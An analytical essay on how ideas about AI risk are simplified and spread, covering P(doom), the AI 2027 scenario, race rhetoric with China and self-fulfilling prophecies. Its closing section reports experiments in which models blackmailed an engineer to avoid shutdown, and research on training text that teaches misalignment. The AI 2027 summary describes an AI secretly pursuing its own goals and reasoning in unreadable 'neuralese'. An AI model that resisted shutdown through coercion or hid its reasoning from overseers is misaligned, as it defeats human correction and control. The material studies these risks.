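| 1 | 4.3 million words a year, at three hours of talk per workday |
| 10 | A couple of books |
| 100 | Several blog posts |
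| 1,000 | One blog post |
| Thousands | About five words |

AI developers belong in the bottom row. Raemon warned that all the numbers were made up, and later put the true limit at between two and seven words in a review quoted under the post's earlier version, *you have four words*. The reasoning is that an idea keeps shrinking until someone who is only half listening can pass it on, and that person can hold only a few things in mind at once. If authors don't shorten their own message, other people will do it for them, perhaps badly.

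Raemon had watched this happen in effective altruism. Several articles had argued that the movement lacked people with particular skills. Readers shortened this to "EA is talent constrained", and many talented people concluded that EA organizations must be short of people like them.

The argument is easy to refute if it is taken as a law. One commenter asked whether an audience of 100,000 gets only one word, and pointed out that millions of people have read all of Harry Potter. Another thought at least a thousand effective altruists had a book's worth of reading in common. Walmart coordinates more than two million employees with the help of managers, training and pay. An AI company has these too, so it can teach its staff a long document. The limit applies to outsiders, who can't make anyone read anything and depend on what developers choose to repeat to each other.

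### Paperclips, parrots and P(doom)

In 2003 Nick Bostrom illustrated his point about worthless goals with a superintelligence that only tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the builders try to give the machine good goals and fail, and it ends up wanting something nobody asked for: tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips.

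In the popular version, a factory owner orders an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too literally. This leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the builders may not be able to choose the machine's goals at all. It also makes the problem look easy to solve, since the owner could give a better order or test the machine first. A newspaper opinion piece carried by To Vima argues that before anyone gives AI the power to make "paperclips to the exclusion of all other human wants", people will have tested it repeatedly on small matters, such as recommending television shows. That is a fair answer to the popular version but not to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, because a clever machine with goals of its own would have a reason to pass the tests.

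Developers know the paperclip story. According to press reports in 2023, an Anthropic employee had thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo delivered to OpenAI's office. The joke works with either version of the story, so it doesn't show which one developers believe. The optimists in Koçak and colleagues' podcast study thought AI would have only the drives its engineers give it, which fits the popular version. But engineers could easily get that view from ordinary software, which mostly goes wrong by following bad instructions.

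"Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper dealt instead with the energy and money that large models consume, the prejudices they absorb from unchecked text, and the readiness of readers to see a mind behind fluent sentences. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper before it appeared, and says the company fired her.

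People who call language models "stochastic parrots" now usually mean that the models can't really think. This version keeps a claim about ability and leaves out the expense, energy use and prejudice that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also described. Developers took it up mostly to make fun of it. Sam Altman tweeted in December 2022, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". As a prediction about ability, the slogan now looks wrong, since models write much of the code at the companies that make them. A developer who has refuted the slogan may think he has also refuted the paper, but a model can write excellent code and still consume a great deal of energy and repeat the prejudices in its training data.

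In the case of P(doom), developers adopted the short version of the idea completely. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have coined the term on LessWrong in about 2009, and in 2010 he used it to mock organizations that raise money by predicting doom. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records that Yudkowsky dislikes the term, though many people assume he invented it. He objects that the probability depends on what people do, that two people can give the same number for different reasons, and that most people who give one have had no practice in putting numbers on beliefs. He compares the term's social role to that of an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has refused to give an interviewer his number because he thinks the custom of asking makes such guesses seem more important than they are.

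A bare percentage also omits what counts as doom, and by when. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead a safety team at OpenAI, published estimates of a 50% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that most people would die as a result of building it. Within a week, a newspaper reported in a headline that he gave a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". Dario Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", whereas Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for AI killing everyone within a decade. Because these two figures describe different outcomes, they don't show that Amodei is more worried than Hubinger.

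Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone could check his figure against the parish records. Someone's P(doom) is only a measure of that person's confidence, but a television viewer who hears that the chance is 50/50 will naturally think somebody has measured it. Cosmos concludes that such a number can't be wrong about the world and is therefore nearly useless. That goes too far, because the forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said in advance which events by 2030 would raise or lower their estimates, so one can at least check whether they revise them as they said they would. In the press, the number lost even its meaning as a probability. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) treated it as an opinion about the industry, telling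 readers that a high one "means you're a doomer" who thinks AI is developing too recklessly.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people who make AI more capable at frontier companies for their p(doom). If an engineer says 80%, the conversation can skip explaining the danger and go straight to what she should do about it. If she says less than 1%, she probably doesn't know the arguments. The first inference is sound, but the second is doubtful, because the sceptics in Rosenberg's study could summarize the arguments well after eight weeks and still said 0.12%. The essay also cites Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance of everyone dying above 50%, which is a small example of an idea changing as it is retold. That figure was his impression before he allowed for the opinions of people who disagree with him, and his considered figure is 10% to 20%.

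### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. He wrote the scenario with the prizewinning forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander rewrote the text to make it entertaining. Manuel reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and urged people to share it with newcomers and sceptics.

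The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Early in 2026 the systems make its progress on algorithms 50% faster, and a year later they triple it. China steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. During that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming every human at everything. In one ending, OpenBrain races on with an AI that is secretly pursuing its own goals, and humanity dies. In the other, the company slows down enough to regain control.

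*AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. It presents the pace of change in 2027 as roughly a median guess, and says the real pace could plausibly be five times slower or faster. The changes it forecasts for that year, in which AI overtakes people, could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The title conveys none of this uncertainty. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that many readers seemed unaware of the research supplements, which he considered the difference between a cool story and a serious contribution to the debate.

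The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about the scenario on his podcast and told listeners that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us", bringing either a strange utopia or a threat to kill everyone. He kept the uncertainty and both endings but left out the range of dates. Vice President JD Vance told Douthat soon afterwards that he had read the scenario. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* described it as a report "predicting dire outcomes from AI development" and left out the ending in which humanity survives.

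Alexander especially hoped that AI 2027 would influence readers inside the companies. He argued that if events move as fast as in the story, outsiders won't have time to campaign or pass laws, so safety will depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers and how much the rest of the staff grumble. He therefore opposed efforts to get worried employees to quit. In the story's bad ending, the AIs stop reasoning in English and begin to think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that their makers can't read. Alexander wanted researchers who were considering such a design to remember this, even if they had forgotten nearly everything else in the story, and ask themselves whether this wasn't the decision that doomed humanity in "that AI 2027 thing".

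It is hard to say whether this worked. Axios reports that the scenario got a lot of attention from AI researchers, but not whether any of them changed a plan. In July 2025, three months after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a joint paper urging developers to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. The paper's subject and the people involved are consistent with the scenario having had an influence. But safety researchers had been discussing the matter for years, and Kokotajlo could have persuaded his co-authors without any of them reading the story. AI researchers also influenced the scenario, because the team had asked them how much AI assistants would speed up their work and used the answers in the forecast.

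Critics say the race with a Chinese rival, which takes up most of the plot, overshadows the warning. In the story, American AI might turn out to be safe but Chinese AI never does, so making AI safe and making America win look like the same task. Critics also say the story resembles OpenAI's business plan. The company with the most computing power wins, and in the better ending the government shuts down its American competitors' projects and sells it most of their computers. The story could make an investor more eager to buy shares.

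Both sides cite Vance's interview. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Critics say this shows that *AI 2027* failed completely with its most important reader. Defenders reply that Washington had been preoccupied with competition from China for a decade before the scenario appeared, and that getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause outright is a remarkable success for one piece of writing.

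The interview can't settle this, because nobody asked Vance the same question before he read the scenario. The defenders are probably right that he didn't get his fear of China from it. But the critics have a point about how the story is written. Its authors meant the race to look like the cause of the disaster, but a hurried reader who already believes in the race will see a reason to speed up. Moussaïd's simulations suggest that each retelling would move such a message closer to what its audience already thought.

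AI 2027's forecasts for 2025 turned out slightly too fast. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of the year, and the best had reached about 75% in June. Its authors later pushed their dates back. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates had always been somewhat later. By then Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The revision was modest, given that they had allowed for a pace five times slower, but it looked like a failed prediction to anyone who remembered only the title.

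In July 2026 the group published a recommendation instead of a story. Axios reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, through a deal among the major powers and a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and share everything except the finished models, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

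### When is a simpler version worth its cost?

Nearly every idea that reaches thousands of people reaches most of them in a simple form, so an author who refuses to simplify mainly gives up control over how others do it. Simplifying works if people who know only the short version would do roughly what the full version recommends. The popular paperclip story does badly by this standard because it leads engineers to write clearer instructions. P(doom) also does badly when it is quoted alone, though it is a tolerable way to start a conversation. A few extra words would fix much of the problem. For example, from "30% if companies carry on like this", the listener learns that the outcome depends on what people do.

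An author who judges a message by its reach can easily misjudge its effect. Suppose a careful essay reaches 100 developers and persuades 30 of them to support a safety measure. A slogan on the same subject reaches 2,000, persuades 60 to support the measure and turns 50 against it because they see it as an attack on their work. An author who counts only views, or only converts, will choose the slogan, even though its net gain is 10 supporters and the essay's is 30.

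"AI 2027" gives a date but no action, so readers supplied the action themselves, and some chose to race. "Delay superintelligence until 2040" at least contains the request, but it omits the condition that the great powers slow down together. An engineer who hears only those four words could object that China won't wait, which is the problem the proposed deal is meant to solve. The authors could test how much this matters with a small experiment in which they tell the short version to twenty engineers who haven't read the proposal, have each explain it to a colleague, and ask the colleagues what the authors want.

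## Can a prediction about AI help to bring itself about?

If enough readers of *AI 2027* decide that America must race China, the race in the story becomes more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton named this kind of effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a description of a situation that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his parable, a rumor spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because frightened depositors withdraw their money.

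Merton's definition requires the prediction to be false at first. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumor would have been accurate. So anyone who says that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling has to show that there was no race, or a much slower one, before the talk began. Later events can't settle this, because a race would follow in either case. Merton noticed that the prophet will point to the outcome as proof that he was right all along.

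Merton also applied the idea to war. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each responds to the other's moves with "defensive" ones, both stockpile weapons, and the expectation helps to cause the war. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that it doesn't come true. Most people who warn that AI will kill everyone hope their warnings will help prevent it in this way.

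A prediction about AI can help to fulfill itself by changing what people do. They may race to build AI, for example, because they expect others to. A prediction can also help to fulfill itself through training data, because developers train language models on text, and some of that text describes how AIs behave. This second route is an exception to Merton's view that self-fulfilling prophecies are peculiar to human affairs, which he illustrated by noting that predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

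### A game with two companies

In this hypothetical example, two AI companies must each decide whether to race or hold back until their systems are safer. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company making the choice.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| The company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

A company that races alone gains the lead but gets only 3, because it has to release a system it hasn't had time to make safe. If both companies expect restraint, they hold back and get 4 each, while if both expect a race, they race and get 2 each. In either case, a company that changed course alone would do worse.

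Suppose one company thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must be above two thirds.

Suppose the company's executives put p at 0.75. Holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75, so they hold back. Then they read in an article that their rival is determined to win, and p falls to 0.6. Now holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so they race. If the rival's executives read the same article and react the same way, each company ends up with 2 instead of 4, and the article seems accurate even if it was wrong when it was published.

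The executives may race even if they don't believe the article. They may know that their rival would prefer to hold back, but expect it to race because the rival's executives have read that the first company is racing. Similarly, in Merton's parable, a depositor who knows that the bank is sound should still join the line if she thinks the others believe the rumor.

Restraint is harder with more companies, because any one of them could spoil it. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, it sees only a 66% chance (0.9^4) that all of them will. That is just under the two-thirds threshold for holding back, so the company races even though it trusts every rival a good deal.

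A message can also change what the companies think is at stake. If executives come to believe that the first company to build AGI will dominate the world, racing alone looks more valuable. If that payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, a company needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it rises to 5, the company should race whatever its rival does, so predictions about the rival no longer matter. Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect. If it lowers the value of racing together from 2 to 1, a company needs only 50% confidence that its rival will hold back.

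The model leaves out a great deal. Real companies can talk to each other, watch each other and slow down gradually. Governments can punish a company that breaks an agreement. Racing also brings in revenue, so it may pay better than holding back regardless of what anyone expects. The table also includes no payoff for the public, which would bear much of the harm from an unsafe system.

### Talk of a race with China

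Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), warned about this kind of talk early on. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they argued that the story of a race and an actual race were both dangerous, because they could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage cooperation. The companies had a good chance to hear the warning. The paper won a prize sponsored by the Partnership on AI, an organization of leading AI firms, according to *Best Paper Award* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Ó hÉigeartaigh ran at the time.

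Companies used the race story anyway. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's later co-authors, collects examples. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one for looser copyright rules.

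Politicians in both parties talk the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down".

A story that is useful to a company can also be true, so the examples don't show that China wasn't racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued separately that it wasn't. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the contest for global dominance a fiction in important respects, since a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He wrote that the actual race to AGI was mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported that most of China's influential policy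 advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They wrote that the government wanted businesses to adopt AI and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) still said that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

If these researchers are right, the American story meets Merton's first condition, because it was false or greatly exaggerated when people began to tell it. There is much less evidence for the next step, that the story is making China race. The best example comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in the summer of 2025. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said that this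 made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

That is one person's remark at one meeting. Chinese policy documents offer a second, weaker clue. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, doesn't mention AGI, but the five-year plan released in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and progress in AI could explain the mention of AGI as well as American rhetoric could. The rhetoric also hasn't made talks impossible, since Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing in September 2026.

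### "Situational Awareness"

The best-known version of the race story came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking information. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. He argued that if models kept improving steadily as developers gave them more data and computing power, AGI would arrive within years and superintelligence would follow. He predicted that superintelligence would become America's most important defense project. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his forecast that poor security at the labs would let key breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

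Aschenbrenner urged Americans to prepare for a Chinese threat that he did not claim to have observed. *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant?*, by the writer Richard Hanania, quotes him as saying that Americans should assume they will face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", because advances in AI will get Beijing's attention as well as Washington's. Hanania thought that Chinese attention to AI would make things worse whether or not the technology could be controlled. By urging America to arm against China, Aschenbrenner's essay may help to bring about the Chinese effort it predicts. But Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to notice trillion-dollar computing clusters in any case, and if he was right, his essay did little to change how China would act.

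AI developers seem to have learned less from the essay than everyone else did. Fortune (2025) interviewed more than a dozen insiders, including friends and former colleagues of Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and his former roommate, said the essay crystallized what many AI researchers already felt. A specialist in AI governance said that Aschenbrenner took "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Aschenbrenner had previewed some of the essay's themes in a talk to OpenAI's staff. The essay may have changed what developers thought other people believed. Once investors and officials were passing it around, executives had more reason to expect rivals to act on it.

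Some safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. A former effective altruism strategist told Fortune that people in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a "race to AGI" that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy".

The essay's effect on government is harder to establish. When Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, read it, he thought that some general would say, "This requires action." In November 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, says that the essay has "reportedly" been influential in policy circles. But the only link between the essay and the commission's recommendation is timing, and the Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October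 2022, long before the essay appeared. According to Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of the essay's political proposals had not been carried out or had been reversed by May 2026. The government had not taken over the leading labs, and it had loosened export controls instead of tightening them.

Investors did more of what Aschenbrenner wanted. He launched a hedge fund alongside the essay to bet on companies that would profit from AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund grew to $45 billion, concentrated in memory chips and data centers. Such investment could help fulfill the forecast, because a company can more easily pay for new factories when its share price rises. The effect was probably small, since a fund that buys shares on the stock market usually pays other investors, not the company, and much larger firms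 were already spending heavily on AI.

In July 2026 the fund suffered something close to Merton's bank run. Chip shares fell, banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet that he would have to sell it. The fund survived with $10 billion. In a letter to investors, he compared the episode to a bank run.

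### How fear and racing feed each other

Fear that AI will kill everyone and determination to build it first both start from the belief that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful. An official who accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity will easily accept that a country controlling one could defeat every other country, and coming second then looks intolerable. A race makes disaster more likely because it leaves less time for safety work, and that danger gives each competitor another reason to keep the technology away from somebody less careful. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google.

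Transformer describes how some of these ideas reached Washington. After ChatGPT appeared, officials became interested in three claims: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Writers on existential risk had discussed all three for years. Together, the claims supported a strategy of holding China back by cutting off its supply of chips. Jason Matheny, one of the officials involved, had previously studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research centers that Transformer credits with shaping the administration's thinking.

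The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the same beliefs make developers careless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He blames the 2026 attack on Hugging Face on this attitude. He may be right, but a company rushing to sell an ordinary product could have been just as reckless.

Predicting a catastrophe can also make it less likely. In the two-company game, fear of catastrophe makes joint racing less attractive and restraint easier. Many of the developers who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow AI down were plainly afraid. Whether frightened people race or hold back probably depends on whether they think anyone could stop the others.

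### The rivalry was already there

Companies and governments had reasons to compete before anyone told them they were in a race, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in their 2018 paper. Research groups were already competing for a few talented people, and in 2017 China had announced its aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The Wire China article also accepts that rivalry between the two countries is inevitable for now.

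The gap between American and Chinese AI is small enough to worry Americans. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Anyone alarmed by that scenario has a reason to care about the American lead, even if no lobbyist mentions it.

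This reply is most convincing for the race between American companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want the same customers and researchers, and would release models quickly even if China had no AI industry. The reply is weaker for the national race, because China's 2017 plan doesn't show that the country was trying to reach AGI first. Rivalry between countries also doesn't by itself make safety tests seem like a concession to a foreign power, since countries compete to sell cars and still require crash tests. Yet the campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". So talk of a race with China has probably done more to weaken rules than to speed up the companies, which were already hurrying.

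Merton's strict definition fits the AI arms race badly, because the rivalry was partly real from the start. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge whose contributors think the arms-race framing can fulfill itself, whether or not it is accurate, by narrowing the choices politicians consider. The idea that a partly true prediction can make itself truer is more plausible than the claim that the race began as pure invention. It is also harder to test, because it is hard to tell how much of today's rivalry would exist without the talk.

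### "Someone will build it anyway"

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. AI developers usually express it as "someone will build it anyway". Researchers at AI labs gave Jasmine Sun this reason for their work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the popular story about AI, including the arms race with China, makes the technology's current path look inevitable.

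How true the sentence is depends on who says it. It is nearly always true for one engineer, because her employer can usually hire somebody else, and mostly true for one company, because its rivals would carry on. It is much less true for all the American frontier companies together. If they stopped, the closest followers would be Chinese companies with roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power, and 80,000 Hours argues that those companies couldn't have kept up without American help, including chips. Someone might still build AGI, but probably later. An engineer who goes from "they would replace me" to "nobody can slow this down" is making a much larger claim without noticing it.

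The argument that someone will build AGI anyway also leaves out timing. If a decision delays AGI by a year, someone still builds it, but safety researchers get another year to work. The value of that year depends on how they use it and on who takes the lead in the meantime.

The belief that someone will build AI anyway can also help make itself true. Suppose 500 engineers have such rare skills that the American labs would lose a year without them. Each would leave if she expected most of the others to leave, but each expects them to stay. So all 500 stay, development continues, and each concludes that she was right. She was right that her own resignation would have changed almost nothing, but the "someone" who will build AI is the 500 of them together, and they stayed because they expected each other to.

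Nobody has measured how much the belief that others will build it anyway affects developers' decisions. Sun's researchers had other reasons too, and this one may sometimes be an excuse. One test would be to ask developers to sign a promise to stop a certain kind of work only if staff at every other leading lab did too. Those who keep building only because others will should be willing to sign, while those with other reasons would look for an objection.

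The July 2026 letter came fairly close to such a promise. It showed that developers wanted restraint, which might have raised executives' confidence in their rivals from, say, 0.6 back to 0.75. Any such effect was limited, because OpenAI started training a significantly more powerful model a month later. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes developing technology that would let countries and companies that distrust each other verify an agreement. In the game, each player could then observe the rival instead of guessing, so a rumor would do less harm. The paper also recommends extending America's lead over China to buy time for safety, which Beijing could easily mistake for racing.

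### What models learn from texts about AI

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. The text includes science fiction about murderous computers, news stories about AI misbehaving, and essays by safety researchers about how a machine might deceive its makers. When someone tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may draw on these descriptions to predict what such an assistant would do, and then behave that way itself. Safety researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what the developers intended.

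In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional scenarios in which they could achieve their goals only by doing harm, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models consistently chose harm over failure, although Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The experiment did not show where this behavior came from.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the role of training text directly by comparing four small language models whose training text differed in what it contained about AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands of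 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*, and the artificial documents described similar situations. Other scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they are a fairer test of whether what the models learned carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
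|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI therefore made these models worse. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, and none on the textbook scenarios, while adding good examples helped much more. The difference between the models remained after Tice and colleagues trained all four to be assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one given good examples.

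Surprisingly, after the assistant training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behavior behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later, though they also found that some ways of adding such documents did lasting harm. They tested small models choosing between two written options, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that runs programs and sends emails.

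Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they concluded that the safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared the models to act on their own. In an unfamiliar situation, a model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories do, a pattern it had most likely learned from science fiction. One clue was that a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

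They therefore had AI models write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They explained the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries or responding calmly to criticism. Training a model on these stories and on documents about the constitution cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

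These results show that good stories help, but not that bad ones caused the blackmail, since good stories could help even if the blackmail had another cause. Tice's filtered model is better evidence that existing texts do harm. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of their stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

Neither team concluded that people should stop writing about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues recommend adding good examples, which worked much better than removing discussion of AI and lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points. Anthropic has used its methods, including the documents and stories, on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million artificial documents for one study, which should be some comfort to authors who worry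 about giving models bad ideas. A company can easily add enough documents to outnumber a gloomy essay in a model's training data, but it has no comparable way to change what its rivals have read.

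## When do warnings provoke opposition, disbelief or violence?

People's reactions to a warning are harder to control than a model's training data, where a company can outweigh a gloomy essay with other text. People may resent the warning, organize against it or mistake it for advertising. Very rarely, someone may treat it as a reason to hurt people.

Psychologists call one of these responses reactance. Jack Brehm proposed in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back, and come to want the forbidden thing more. In the early 1970s, for example, the Miami area banned laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers there rated the cleaning power of phosphate detergents more highly than did shoppers in Tampa, which had no ban.

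Reactance is a response to being told what to do, not to unwelcome news. An engineer loses nothing by hearing that AI might escape human control, but she could lose her job if she is told to stop training models. She might accept the warning and still resent the campaign for a pause.

The "backfire effect" is the idea that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. It comes from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students a news article in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students also read a correction, which said that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion,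 compared with 34% of those who didn't read it. Nyhan and Reifler didn't find the same effect when they repeated the Iraq test the next year, but they did find a similar one when they corrected a claim about Bush's tax cuts.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing partisan issues on which people should be most likely to hold on to their beliefs. None of the corrections backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to study supporters of Donald Trump, who accepted corrections of his claims but liked him no less.

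These experiments were about facts that people could look up, whereas many warnings about AI are forecasts. But the studies of opinion about AI had similar results. Field's readers and the sceptical forecasters hardly changed their views, and few people at the Harvard talk became less worried.

A warning rarely makes a person believe the opposite. It can still strengthen the opposition, because groups and institutions can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 investors dislike the idea of regulating AI but have never acted on it. If a proposed law leads 50 of them to fund a lobbying group, the law gains an organized opponent even though all 1,000 still hold the same views.

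### How the opposition organized

A few pseudonymous Twitter users started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name is a play on effective altruism. In December 2023, Forbes identified the best known of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The founders argued that civilization advances by using more energy and creating more intelligence, that markets guide this process better than any committee, and that people who want to slow AI down are obstructing the process.

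Effective accelerationism was a response to effective altruism, as its name shows. It started before the 2023 letter calling for a pause and before any American legislature had come close to passing a safety law for advanced AI. Since there was hardly any regulation to react to, its founders must have been reacting to the ideas and growing influence of people who worried about AI.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he considered enemies, and Beff Jezos among the people he admired. His argument resembles the one he attacked, since each side holds the other responsible for an enormous number of deaths. It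 also lets engineers see building AI faster as a moral duty, the kind of belief Jan Kulveit expects to spread among builders.

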